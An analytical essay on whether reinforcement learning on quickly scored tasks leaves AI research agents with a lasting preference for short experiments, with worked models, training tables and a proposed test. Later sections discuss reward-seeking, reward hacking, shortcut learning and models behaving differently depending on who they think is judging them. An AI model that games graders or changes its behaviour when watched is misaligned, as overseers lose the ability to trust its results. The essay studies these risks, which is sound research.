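# Short-horizon research preferences in AI agents trained on verifiable tasks

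## The hypothesis and what would count as evidence for it

A research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and interprets experiments with little human help. Many such agents do research on AI itself, where experiments run entirely in software. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes agents that outperform human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it. The agents propose ideas, run experiments and iterate.

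Developers increasingly train research agents by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, receives a score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Each attempt is called an episode, and it ends when the score arrives or the attempt reaches a limit. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), developers trained research and coding agents in 2025 and 2026 using RL over many steps at a time. Training takes a great many episodes, so developers favour checkable tasks, whose results a program can score cheaply and soon. Examples are lowering a model's loss (its error on test data) and speeding up a piece of code.

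An agent rewarded only for quick, scoreable work during training may keep choosing such work afterward, even when it has the time and compute for something slower and better. No published experiment appears to test this directly. The existing evidence is indirect, and most of it has other explanations.

### A week of compute

Suppose an agent has one GPU (the chip on which models train) for a week and must make a small language model train faster. It has enough time for 1,008 ten-minute tuning runs, in each of which it changes a setting and keeps the change if the loss falls. Or it could spend three days on a single run that tests a new idea, such as a redesigned component whose benefit appears only late in training. It would then have time for 576 tuning runs instead of 1,008.

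Tuning is a reasonable choice. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an agent to improve the training code of a small GPT-2 model, in loops of about five minutes. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, report that the agent tried about 700 changes in about two days and found about 20 worth keeping, which together cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11%.

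Whether the agent in the example should tune or gamble depends on three quantities. Let V(n) be the gain it can expect from n tuning runs, p the chance that the new idea works, and G the gain if it does. If gains simply add up, the three-day run is the better choice when

pG > V(1008) − V(576).

The right-hand side can be small, because tuning finds its easy improvements early. In an invented example, if the first 576 tuning runs bring a 10% improvement and the other 432 would add one more percentage point, a long run with a one-in-ten chance of a 25% gain is worth 2.5 points in expectation, against 1 for more tuning. With half the budget, three and a half days, the long run would leave time for only 72 of a possible 504 tuning runs. The agent would give up most of the 10% for the same expected 2.5 points, so ten-minute runs are the better choice. Choosing short experiments because the available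 time or compute makes them the best option is a compute-driven choice, and it isn't evidence of a flaw in the agent.

An experiment's feedback delay is the time between starting it and learning whether it worked, which is ten minutes for a tuning run and three days for the redesigned component. The redesigned component is a slow-to-check idea, meaning that its value shows only after a long or large experiment, or only through later work. Judging when such an idea deserves the compute is part of research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research taste, defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results.

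### The hypothesis, and the two things it runs together

The hypothesis is that RL on checkable tasks with quick feedback gives a research agent a lasting tendency to choose experiments with quick feedback, even when it has the time and compute for longer, more valuable ones. We call this tendency short-horizon preference.

"Preference" here refers only to what the agent picks, not to what it wants. The agent might set p too low for every slow idea, or a habit might override a sound estimate. Language models do show habits of that kind. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), models searching among cups often guessed an answer just after writing that several cups remained possible. These were the base models, before the RL that the paper introduces, so a model can stop too early for reasons unrelated to training on research tasks.

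The hypothesis is hard to establish because of the terms "lasting" and "worth more." To show that the tendency is lasting, researchers have to find it on tasks outside the training set, where the old reward no longer applies. To show that the longer experiment was worth more, they have to know it was the better one, and in real research nobody knows that until someone has run it.

A further difficulty is that checkable tasks both give feedback quickly and give it in a form that a program can score without argument. The AI researcher Jason Wei separates these two properties in the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei's "law" is that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. The conditions for verifiability include "objective truth" (everyone agrees which solutions are good) and, separately, "fast to verify" (a check takes seconds).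 Sudoku solutions are slow to find but quick to check, whereas it takes years to verify a new diet that someone can propose in one sentence.

Mathematics most clearly shows the gap between how long research takes and how hard its result is to check. A proof may take years to find, but once someone has written it in a formal language, a proof-checking program can determine whether it is correct without further research.

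Machine-learning experiments are in this respect closer to the diet than to the Sudoku. Measuring the loss is quick and objective, but the model has to be trained first, so an idea that took a minute to propose may take three days to check. Other research work is quick but has no automatic score, such as spending an hour reading fifty of a model's transcripts to see what kind of mistake it makes.

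An agent with a preference for speed would therefore turn down the three-day run, even though it ends in a clear numerical result, and would abandon a long proof search early, but it would not object to the transcripts. An agent with a preference for checkability would start both the run and the proof search but avoid the transcripts, because nothing scores them. Tasks that are both fast and scoreable, which developers like best for RL, cannot distinguish the two agents.

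A lack of originality is different from either preference. Cunningham and Shetty describe the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a GPT-2-level model in the least time. One of its deepest contributions, a new optimiser called Muon, came from original research and cut training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Feedback on that idea took only about half an hour, so an agent that only adjusts settings in such a contest probably lacks better ideas rather than the time to test them.

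### Partial versions in print

Nobody appears to have published the full hypothesis, but several people have published parts of it, usually as claims about what agents can do rather than what they choose to do.

The most common part of the argument concerns the timing of reward. Reward has to arrive during training, but the value of research often becomes clear only when other people build on it. A developer cannot delay a training update until next year's large model shows whether a proposed method helped, so it rewards something it can measure sooner. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI development published in April 2025, a fictional company finds research taste hard to train because of "longer feedback loops and less data availability". This is an argument that AI agents will lack a skill. In the scenario, the company closes the gap by automating coding and then producing training environments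 for taste. Human experience also suggests the gap need not be permanent, since doctoral students learn to run year-long projects without first being scored on hundreds of similar ones.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems become good at what they get to practise, and that automated researchers confined to a datacentre would raise evaluation scores without a matching gain in the outside world. This argument is also about ability and measurement rather than a preference for short projects. An agent could fit Reed's description while running only experiments that last a month or longer, provided they ended in a benchmark score.

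*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on long research and development tasks, comes closer to a claim about behaviour, warning that reward may "reinforce shortcut-seeking rather than improve research quality". But taking shortcuts is different from preferring short experiments, because an agent can exploit a flawed score after a three-day run as easily as after a ten-minute one.

*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Yang, He-Yueya and Liang, 2025) comes closest to observing the effect. The researchers trained a small language model by RL on tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions. As training went on, the model's programs ran for less and less time, and on one text-classification task it settled on a simple method that finished in under a second and scored worse than slower ones. The researchers traced the drift to their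 training set-up, in which quick attempts finished sooner and so contributed more updates. The drift stopped when they weighted each update by how long the attempt had taken. RL did produce a bias towards speed here, but the researchers observed it on the tasks the model was training on, and they did not test whether the model would carry the bias to a new project with time to spare.

Cunningham and Shetty explain shallow results without appealing to preference. In their apple-picking model, agents make the improvements within their reach and then stall. They expect pretraining (the long first stage of training on text) to be hard for agents because its long feedback cycle makes it expensive to tell whether a change works at scale. A human would face the same expense.

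### Four other reasons to run short experiments

An agent that keeps choosing ten-minute runs may not have a short-horizon preference. The most obvious alternative explanation is that it has limited compute, which is possible wherever an evaluator fixes the budget. TasteVal allows each attempt 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU. A three-day run would exceed that limit, so the absence of such runs in TasteVal is not evidence of a short-horizon preference.

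The agent may also lack the ability to carry a long project. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, expresses this ability as a time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) put the figure at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 as of May 2026, and stronger models have come out since. A three-day training run can still fit within that horizon, because the horizon counts human labour and the run is mostly waiting. Setting it up might take an afternoon. Limited ability better explains why an agent would avoid a long chain of experiments, each depending on the last, than why it would avoid a single long run.

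Ability also complicates the evidence because an agent that often botches long projects *should* avoid them, so weakness and preference can produce the same choices. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) asked agents to beat the results of five published papers. The faults they report include impatience, poor management of time and resources, and too much confidence in weak hypotheses. Each of these faults fits a weak agent about as well as one with a learned preference for short projects.

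Short-horizon behaviour could also come from the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and limits. A ten-minute timeout on commands would make any model look impatient, and so would a prompt asking for frequent progress reports. One way to check is to change the scaffold. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that agents dropped ambitious ideas after small tests. They repeated one of their two projects with a different model in a different scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures. That makes a quirk of one scaffold a less likely explanation, but the two scaffolds could share a limitation. The coauthors also disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judgement or the ability to let go of an early conclusion.

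The last alternative is that the habit predates RL. A language model first learns from human text, and the machine-learning papers in it are full of small comparisons, standard datasets and tuned settings. An agent that imitates those papers will run similar experiments. Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried four times to generate machine-learning papers with a pipeline of six language-model agents. Three attempts failed, and the recurring problems included a "bias toward training data defaults" and weak taste in experimental design. Four attempts can show that such a bias exists, but not much about its size. Tang and Yang (2026) make the broader claim in their title, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, but copied habits and RL would both produce that narrowing.

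The explanations differ in what should happen when someone changes the agent's circumstances.

| Explanation for the short experiments | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Short-horizon preference | Copies trained on fast-scored tasks choose fewer long experiments than equally able copies trained on slow-scored tasks, and a bigger budget does not close the gap |
| Compute-driven choice | The share of long experiments rises with the budget, whatever the training |
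| Too little ability | The avoidance disappears once somebody competent carries out the experiments for the agent |
| Instructions or scaffold | The same model runs long experiments after a change of prompt, time limit or tools |
| Habits from pretraining text | The model has the same leaning before any RL, most strongly in fields whose papers report short experiments |

These predictions assume that the leaning has a single cause. A real agent might well have a copied habit that RL then strengthened, in which case the leaning would be present before RL and larger after it.

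### The decisive test

The table suggests an experiment. Experimenters would train two copies of one model by RL on the same research problems, scoring one copy's work after a ten-minute run and the other's after a run of, say, eight hours, so that only the second copy could earn reward for ideas that are slow to check. After matching the copies for ability, they would give both the same new problems, scaffold and ample budget, and measure the share of compute each copy spends on long experiments.

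The experimenters should choose new problems on which they have already run the alternatives and know that the long experiment gives the better result. For example, one method might look worse than its rival at ten minutes but clearly better at three days. They can then compare each copy's choices with the best available plan. Otherwise, a difference between the copies is hard to interpret, because the slow-scored copy may have learned to prefer long runs even when they don't help. The experimenters should also run the test at several budgets, to see which choices are driven by compute, and include a third copy that had no RL on research tasks, to see which habits come from the pretraining text.

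Training two more copies would separate the effects of speed and checkability. A judge, usually another model, would score both copies against a written list of criteria (a rubric reward), but one would train on quick tasks and the other on long ones. If the copies with short episodes avoid long experiments whether a program or a judge scores them, the cause is speed. If the program-scored copies avoid work without an automatic score, regardless of episode length, the cause is checkability.

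Matching for ability is the hardest part to get right. A sensible precaution is to copy the setup of TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn), in which the model under test only proposes and interprets experiments while a second, fixed model writes the code and runs them, so that poor engineering isn't mistaken for a short-horizon preference. TasteVal scores a model by its compute multiplier, which is how many times less experimental compute it needs than a reference expert to reach the same score. The best model, which refused one of the eight tasks and made six attempts at each of the other seven, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a wide 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Most of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and would affect both copies in the same way, so comparing them on the same tasks would be more precise than the interval suggests. Even so, two copies that look equally able could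 differ enough in ability to affect the result.

Existing agents cannot replace the purpose-trained copies. *Autonomous Research Agents* notes that a released research agent typically comes with its trained model and data but without a re-runnable specification of the reward used to train it, so outsiders cannot sort existing agents into fast-scored and slow-scored groups.

Computing cost is probably a large part of why nobody has run the experiment. Ten thousand episodes take about 1,700 GPU-hours if each scoring run lasts ten minutes, and 80,000 if each lasts eight hours. A university group could run a small version. Yang and colleagues trained their model on each task in one to three days on eight GPUs, or at most about 580 GPU-hours per task. But their model had three billion parameters, and a model that size can barely run a research project of any length. If it showed no short-horizon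 preference, that would be weak evidence about the large agents that prompted the worry.

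## How training on quickly scored tasks could shape an agent's choices

Nobody has run that experiment, so the case for the hypothesis rests largely on how RL works. The hypothesis is about what an agent will do after training, when it has more time. RL theory gives much weaker predictions about that than about what the agent will learn to do on its training tasks, where its predictions are fairly firm.

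### How a reward changes a choice

The simplest form of RL for a language model is the policy gradient. The model reads a prompt x and produces an output a, which for a research agent can be everything it does in an episode. The training program gives the output a reward R and then adjusts the model's parameters θ, the numbers that determine its behaviour:

θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | x)

π(a | x) is the probability that the model produces output a given input x, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make that output more likely. The baseline b is roughly the average reward on the task, and α sets the size of the step. The update makes outputs with above-average reward more likely and those with below-average reward less likely.

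Now suppose the model has a single choice to make. It picks a long experiment with probability q and short ones with probability 1 − q. The log-odds of the long experiment are log(q / (1 − q)), and one update changes them on average by

α q(1 − q)(R_L − R_S),

where R_L and R_S are the average rewards that follow the long and the short choice. The direction of change depends only on which choice earns more in training. The factor q(1 − q) slows learning down when the model nearly always picks the same thing, because training then produces few examples of the alternative.

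Duration appears nowhere in these formulas, yet training can still change how long a model's experiments are. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a general account of why. They call any measurable property of an output a trait and give each output a trait score s. They write ω for an output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average trait level after the update is then the average of ωs over the old outputs. Since ω averages 1, the change in the trait level is

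ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s] = Cov(ω, s).

A trait spreads when outputs that have it gain probability, whether or not training rewards the trait itself. Biologists describe this with the Price equation, from George Price's 1970 work on natural selection. A tendency to run short experiments can spread this way because short experiments happen to go with high scores.

The equation assumes only that an output keeps the same trait score from one update to the next and that the update gives no probability to outputs that had none before. But it only relates a change in the trait to the change in the probabilities, so a researcher must already know how the probabilities changed to use it.

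### Long runs that never score

An agent that has to improve a training method might have two options. It could run a two-hour sweep over the method's settings, which gains 2 points on a benchmark. Each further sweep gains two-thirds as much as the one before, so the total gain from sweeps approaches 6 points. Or it could test a new idea in a 30-hour run, which gains 20 points with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Long runs succeed or fail independently, and a second success adds nothing to the first.

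| Time available | Expected gain from sweeps only | Expected gain from long runs only |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4.8 | 0 |
| 30 hours | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| 100 hours | 6.0 | 15.7 |

With 100 hours, the agent has time for three long runs. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, so together they are worth about 15.7 points.

Suppose the developer trains the agent in 8-hour episodes. An agent that starts the long run has nothing to submit when the episode ends, so it scores 0, while an agent that runs four sweeps scores 4.8. If the agent begins by choosing each plan half the time, and α is 0.1, the probability that it chooses the long run drops to 10% in fewer than 30 updates and to 1% after roughly 225. The probability then keeps falling towards zero, but more and more slowly.

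For 8-hour episodes this is the right lesson. It becomes a problem if the developer later wants the agent to use more time, because the agent has to try the long run before the reward can favour it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that exploration determines what the reward function evaluates. In 30-hour episodes the long run beats sweeps by 2 points, and at the same α the agent would need about 540 updates to go from choosing the long run 1% of the time back to 50%. In 100-hour episodes the advantage is larger and about 110 updates would be enough, but each episode takes more than twelve times as long as the original ones.

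Even those figures assume that every batch of episodes contains the expected share of long runs. GRPO, the RL method that Soubki and colleagues use, has the model attempt each task several times, eight in their experiments, and scores each attempt relative to the others in its group. When the model picks the long run 1% of the time, only about one group in thirteen contains a long run, and at 0.1% only one in 125 does. The long run may then stay rare for a long time because training includes too few episodes to sample it often. Soubki and colleagues saw the limiting case in a toy simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A trait that correlated with quality spread, but a trait that none of the answers had could not become more or less common.

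The example is harsher than real research because many long training runs produce something useful along the way. An agent could submit a half-trained model or judge an idea from the first hours of its loss curve. An eight-hour limit on episodes therefore does the most harm to ideas that look no better than the alternatives until late in training. As the limit gets longer, it excludes fewer ideas, and SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes a trend towards models operating autonomously for longer.

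### Discounting later rewards

Textbook RL discounts later rewards, usually by multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for each unit of time before they arrive. At a discount of 5% an hour, the 30-hour run in the example is worth 8 × 0.95³⁰, or 1.72 points, and a single two-hour sweep is worth 2 × 0.95², or 1.81. The agent would choose the sweep even though the long run gains four times as much on average.

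That comparison is biased towards the long run, because an agent that skips it can use all 30 hours to run fifteen sweeps, which are worth about 4.5 discounted points. Against that alternative, a discount of only 1.2% an hour is enough to make the long run the worse choice. Unlike a cut-off, a discount would push the agent towards short experiments however long its episodes were.

RL for language models probably doesn't discount over time in this way, though. In GRPO as Soubki and colleagues describe it, each output receives one reward, and the update compares that reward with the rest of the group, regardless of how many hours passed before the score arrived. Methods for multi-step agents that do discount usually count the agent's actions instead of hours, which can favor long experiments. If each experiment takes one action and the discount is 5% per action, the long run keeps 7.6 of its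 8 points, while a long series of sweeps is worth about 5.2. But if the agent checks on its run every ten minutes, it takes 180 actions, and the discount reduces the run's value to almost nothing. An agent trained in this way might learn to check on runs less often rather than to avoid long ones.

A developer can also penalize waiting by charging the agent for compute. At a quarter of a point per hour, the long run would be worth 0.5 points and a single sweep 1.5. The drift towards quick programs that Yang and colleagues saw on Kaggle tasks is a subtler version of this effect. Both come from choices about the training set-up that a developer can see and undo. Discounting is therefore the weakest of the three routes in practice, though in theory it most obviously produces impatience.

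### Tasks chosen because they are cheap to score

Even if a developer sets no time limit and doesn't discount later rewards, an agent could still learn to avoid long experiments because of the tasks chosen for training. Developers favour tasks with checkable results, and quick experiments are probably the best way to make progress on most of them.

*Scientific discovery as a training environment for Superintelligence*, a blog post by shash42, explains why it's hard to avoid favouring quickly scored tasks. The post argues for training models on scientific research because it would teach long-horizon planning and efficient use of experiments. But it acknowledges that experiments can take a long time to produce the outcomes used as training signals. It estimates that training AI scientists on research that runs entirely on computers would take many orders of magnitude more compute and time than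 anything built so far. Until someone finds a way around this, training sets will over-represent research that can be scored quickly.

Here the agent learns from a biased sample of problems, whereas a cut-off punishes it for long runs that would have succeeded. Suppose long runs succeed 40% of the time on research problems in general but only 5% of the time on the problems that made it into training. In training, a long run is then worth 1 point, compared with 6 for sweeps. The agent correctly learns that long runs are a waste of time on the training problems, but it will be wrong if it applies the same judgement to research in general.

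The harm from misjudging a long run's chance of success depends on the budget. With 30 hours, sweeps are the better plan only if that chance is below 30%. With 100 hours, enough for three long runs, the threshold falls to about 11%. An agent that has come to believe the chance is 25%, when it is really 40%, would wrongly choose sweeps in the 30-hour project but still choose long runs in the 100-hour one. So moderately biased estimates lead to mistakes when the budget is tight, but to few when it is generous. Under the hypothesis, the preference persists even with compute to spare. For that to happen, the agent's estimates would have to be far off, or it would have to be acting on something other than its estimates.

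shash42 informally reports a related habit, saying that models respond to research discussions with "way too many, far too inefficient experiments" to test any hypothesis. That would make sense for a model trained on tasks where experiments took almost no time or resources. But this is one person's impression, and other explanations, such as limited ability or habits copied from published papers, fit it just as well.

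### What carries over to a larger budget

All three routes explain why an agent would choose short experiments during training, but training on one budget doesn't settle whether the habit would continue under a different budget. Two hypothetical agents illustrate why.

Before RL, both agents start the long run 28% of the time when given 8 hours and 87% of the time when given 100 hours. The habit agent's log-odds of starting it are a for a small budget and a + c for a large one, where a is its general inclination for or against long runs and c is a fixed bonus for large budgets. The estimating agent works out the expected gain of each plan in the time available, and its log-odds are β times the difference between them, so a higher β means that it follows its estimates more strictly.

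A developer trains both agents in 8-hour episodes until each starts the long run only 1% of the time. In the habit agent, training lowers a but leaves c alone, because large budgets never come up. Given 100 hours, this agent now starts the long run 16% of the time, down from 87%. In the estimating agent, training raises β, because following the estimates more strictly leads to fewer hopeless long runs. With 100 hours the estimates favour the long run, so the probability of starting it rises from 87% to more than 99.9%. Both agents start the long run equally rarely in 8-hour episodes, but the training has given the habit agent a strong short-horizon preference and made the estimating agent better at choosing long experiments.

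Real models presumably combine both mechanisms, in unknown proportions. Soubki and colleagues showed in one experiment that small models can behave like the habit agent. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a model with about half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint about the answer. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every hint in an evaluation where all the hints were wrong.

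The model thus learned a shortcut that was useful in training and kept using it where it was useless. Still, the analogy with research agents is loose. The model had to reply with a single letter and no working, so the hint was probably a better guide than its own arithmetic. The evaluation prompts also gave no sign that the hints had become unreliable, whereas an agent that gets 100 hours for a project can usually read that in its instructions.

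Training in which the right choice changes with the budget would push a model towards behaving like the estimating agent. Suppose half of the episodes last 8 hours and half last 100, and the prompt states which. An agent that picks its plan by budget averages about 10.2 points per episode, compared with 5.4 for always running sweeps and 7.8 for always starting long runs. Reading the budget now earns more reward, and even the habit agent would learn the right values of a and c.

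If the prompt doesn't state the budget, the agent needs one plan that does reasonably well in both cases. Of the two fixed plans, sweeps do better when fewer than a third of the episodes are long. But an agent can do better than either by running sweeps for eight hours and, if the episode continues, using the remaining 92 hours for three long runs. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* discusses the more general case in which developers switch between different training objectives. It predicts general-purpose strategies, separate strategies for separate conditions, or strategies that keep replacing each other, depending on how easily the model can tell the environments apart and how strongly training pushes it to share internal machinery between them. This suggests that varying research budgets helps most when the agent can find out which budget it has.

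An agent trained with a single short time budget has no reason to check how much time it has. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes an extreme version of this problem, a sandbox whose automatic scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task. Doing the task earns reward in every situation, so the reward cannot teach the agent that some situations call for something else. Similarly, if an agent trains only in 8-hour episodes, the reward cannot teach it to choose differently when it has a different amount of time.

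*Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) reviews theoretical results on when an agent needs a model of its environment to perform well. On simple tasks, an agent can succeed by always taking the same action, without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that an agent that performs well enough on every goal in a sufficiently rich family of multi-step tasks must contain an accurate model of how its environment responds to its actions. The theorem assumes that the agent observes its environment fully and chooses its actions without randomness, and neither assumption holds for a language model doing research. Even so, the result suggests that doing well across a wide range of budgets would require something like the estimating agent's calculation, whereas an agent trained on only one budget can keep a fixed habit.

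The state of the model before RL matters too. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* emphasises "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which small initial leanings grow during training. A research agent that mostly runs sweeps at the start could improve at sweeps but not at long runs, because it gets little practice at long runs. The reward gap between the two would then widen, and the agent would run even more sweeps. By the end, it would be weaker at long runs and also in the habit of avoiding them.

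### What varied training favours

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to predict from measurements which traits will spread when developers train on many different environments. Its formal framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The coauthors tested it on several RL pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. The paper's leading example of such a strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on it.

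An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows the reasoning behind this prediction most clearly. It assumes that in each training attempt, the agent either reasons about reward or relies on a local skill suited to that one environment. Each approach improves with use, and both can reach perfect performance. Progress in one environment carries over to others, and more so the more similar they are.

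In a single environment, the local skill often wins out over reward-seeking because it starts out good enough or improves quickly. Reward-seeking can win there only if it earns more from the start or improves much faster. A local skill for speeding up code doesn't help much with labelling images, but working out what the grader checks helps with both, so practice at it accumulates as environments are added. If reward-seeking carries over at least as well as local skills and brings some advantage on average, it takes over once the environments are varied enough. In the simulations, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs.

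The toy model depends on some strong assumptions, several of which its author lists. It assumes that improving a local skill does nothing for the reward-seeking approach, which the author considers "probably pretty unrealistic". It also assumes that gains from different environments simply add up and that all environments are present throughout training. The model leaves out penalties for slowness, so it can't show whether varied training makes agents hurry.

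Whether training is predicted to produce a fixed taste for speed or a general search for whatever is scored depends on which features of the tasks vary. A developer could assemble five hundred tasks from fifty fields, all with an 8-hour limit, and "run quick experiments" would work on every one. A taste for speed would then carry over from task to task as well as reward-seeking does, and the model could acquire it without any idea of what a grader is. The variety of subjects therefore gives reward-seeking no advantage over a taste for speed, and may well strengthen both. If the time limits also vary, from ten minutes to 100 hours, a fixed taste for speed loses points on all the longer tasks, and only a strategy that takes the limit into account does well on every task. A hundred similar tasks with different deadlines could therefore discourage a fixed taste for speed more than a thousand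 different tasks with the same deadline.

A reward-seeking agent wouldn't have a short-horizon preference in the strict sense. If it had 100 hours and received a benchmark score at the end, it should choose the long runs, because they earn 15.7 points. Its weakness would appear in projects that have no score or whose value becomes clear only after years. There it might aim for whatever measurable result resembles a grader's criterion, which would be a preference for checkable results rather than quick ones.

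In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Alex Meinke, one of van der Weij's coauthors, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking. Reward-hacking means taking actions that earn high reward but that the designers didn't intend, while reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn reward. An agent can prefer quick experiments without doing either. If it runs sweeps in an 8-hour episode, it is doing what its designers wanted, and it doesn't need to be thinking about reward. Monitoring for cheating or for talk of graders would therefore miss this preference.

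It is uncertain how often RL produces reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of several motivations that training would reward equally, and considers it far from certain that any of them will arise. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce an Apollo and OpenAI experiment on reward-seeking with the open model Olmo 3 but did not find the effect. Puria (2026), in the forum note *Puria's Shortform*, writes that models adjust their behaviour strongly to whoever they believe is judging them, and that score-seeking models tend to follow automated graders to the letter. This complicates measurement, because an agent might choose short experiments in anything that looks like a benchmark and plan quite differently in a project that a human will read, or the other way round.

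### The case that no such preference would form

A sceptic can accept the arithmetic above and still expect no short-horizon preference in a capable research agent. Before RL begins, a language model has already been trained on a lot of text about deadlines, budgets and research planning, and its instructions usually state how long it has. RL rewards results by the deadline, not speed, so the easiest adjustment is to get better at judging what can be finished in time. An agent that adjusts this way is the estimating agent, and it would choose longer experiments if it had more time. On this view, people who worry about short episodes mistake a sensible response to a deadline for a trait.

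The argument is a serious objection to the claim that short episodes must produce the preference. It also explains why results from small models, such as the hint experiment, may not generalise. A model with half a billion parameters has far less understanding of its situation to draw on than the agents that do research in 2026.

Its weak point is the claim about the easiest adjustment. A model can know that 100 hours justify a long run and still not act on it, like the models in the cup-searching experiment. The policy gradient makes everything in a successful output more likely, including the reasoning the agent wrote on the way, regardless of what best explains the high score.

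Suppose two agents each write a line of reasoning before running their sweeps. The first writes that a 30-hour run can't finish within the 8-hour limit, and the second writes that quick experiments are the most productive way to work. Both earn 4.8 points, and the update reinforces both lines equally, so nothing in the 8-hour episodes corrects the second. With a 100-hour limit, the first agent's reasoning would favor a long run, while the second's would still favor sweeps. Which line becomes more common depends mainly on how often the model wrote each before training and on whether other tasks reward one more than the other.

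The sceptic's conclusion depends on what models write in their reasoning, which researchers could check without running the full experiment. They could collect an agent's reasoning at several points during RL on short episodes and count how often it justifies a short experiment by the time limit and how often by a general rule. If reasoning about the limit holds steady or becomes more common, the agent is probably learning to estimate. If general rules replace it, or the agent stops giving reasons for its choice, a lasting habit becomes more likely. The count would only be suggestive, because the written reasoning may not be what causes the choice. Giving the agent a few test prompts with a 100-hour budget at the same points in training would show whether its choices were changing too.

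## What agents are trained on and what training experiments show

The arguments about cut-offs and biased samples assume that developers train research agents mostly on tasks they can score within minutes, and the published systems fit that assumption. Their results also come closer to testing the hypothesis than theory can, because they show which choices became more common during training.

### The training tasks

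Four published systems use RL on research tasks. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose better ways of training language models, and scored each idea by running it. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on Kaggle competitions and gave partial credit to programs that failed partway. In *Learning What to Investigate Next*, Samanta, Efroni and colleagues (2026) trained a model only to choose the next investigation. The agent in *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) edits one file of training code, runs it and tries again. A fifth system uses imitation instead of RL. In *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling*, Cai and Behl (2026) trained small models on about 500 synthetic tasks in the format of MLGym, a benchmark of 13 machine-learning tasks.

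| System | Task | Limit on an episode | Time to a score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, pretraining | Propose an idea for lowering a small language model's loss | One idea, at most 8,192 tokens with its reasoning | One 25-minute run on eight GPUs | 1 divided by the loss, or 0 if the run fails |
| Si and colleagues, post-training | Propose an idea for improving the RL algorithm GRPO | Same | One run of fixed length on one GPU | Accuracy on maths problems, or 0 if the run fails |
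| Yang and colleagues | Write a program for one of 12 Kaggle tasks | One program, or one revision of an earlier program | The program's own run time: under 1 second for one solution to a text task, 115 seconds for another | The competition score; failed programs start at −10 and earn 0.1 for each stage they reach |
| Samanta and colleagues | Find formulas, physical laws, causal networks or better small neural networks | A maximum number of investigations | A quick score after each investigation | The rise in the best quick score so far |
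| *AutoResearch-RL* | Edit a neural network's training code | A strict time limit on each run | About 5 minutes | Lower loss on validation data |
| Cai and Behl (imitation) | About 500 synthetic machine-learning tasks | 50 rounds of reasoning and commands | However long the agent's own jobs take on one GPU | None; the model copies successful attempts |

These experiments are short by the standards of the field. According to *AgentJet* (2026), which describes a framework for training agents, an experiment in an RL study often lasts more than 10 hours and sometimes several days. Ten hours is 24 times as long as the 25-minute pretraining runs and about 120 times as long as an experiment in *AutoResearch-RL*.

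The table also gives some evidence that discounting is the least important of the three routes to a short-horizon preference. Yang et al. and Samanta et al. both set the discount to zero, so a later reward counted as much as an early one.

In *AutoResearch-RL*, an agent running five-minute experiments reached a loss of 2.681 bits per byte after 101 experiments (a night), 2.634 after 618 (a weekend) and 2.608 after 2,147 (a week). The last five days lowered the loss by 0.026, or about 1%. In the example of a week of compute, this is the right-hand side of the inequality, the gain from tuning that the agent would give up by trying something slower. The gain is small, but a slow idea with a one-in-ten chance of working would still have to lower the loss by 0.26, or about 10%, to be worth those five days.

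Cai and Behl had GPT-5 invent tasks from 1,000 machine-learning topics, repair the broken ones and attempt each of the 500 remaining tasks up to 256 times. They kept the attempts that contained at least one successful submission and ran to no more than 48,000 tokens, about 34,000 in all, and cut these to 32,000 tokens. Training two small Qwen3 models to imitate these attempts raised their MLGym scores by 9% and 12%. Cai and Behl note that the synthetic tasks could also be used for RL, but that this would be challenging because each attempt may include long GPU jobs and scores on different tasks can have very different scales.

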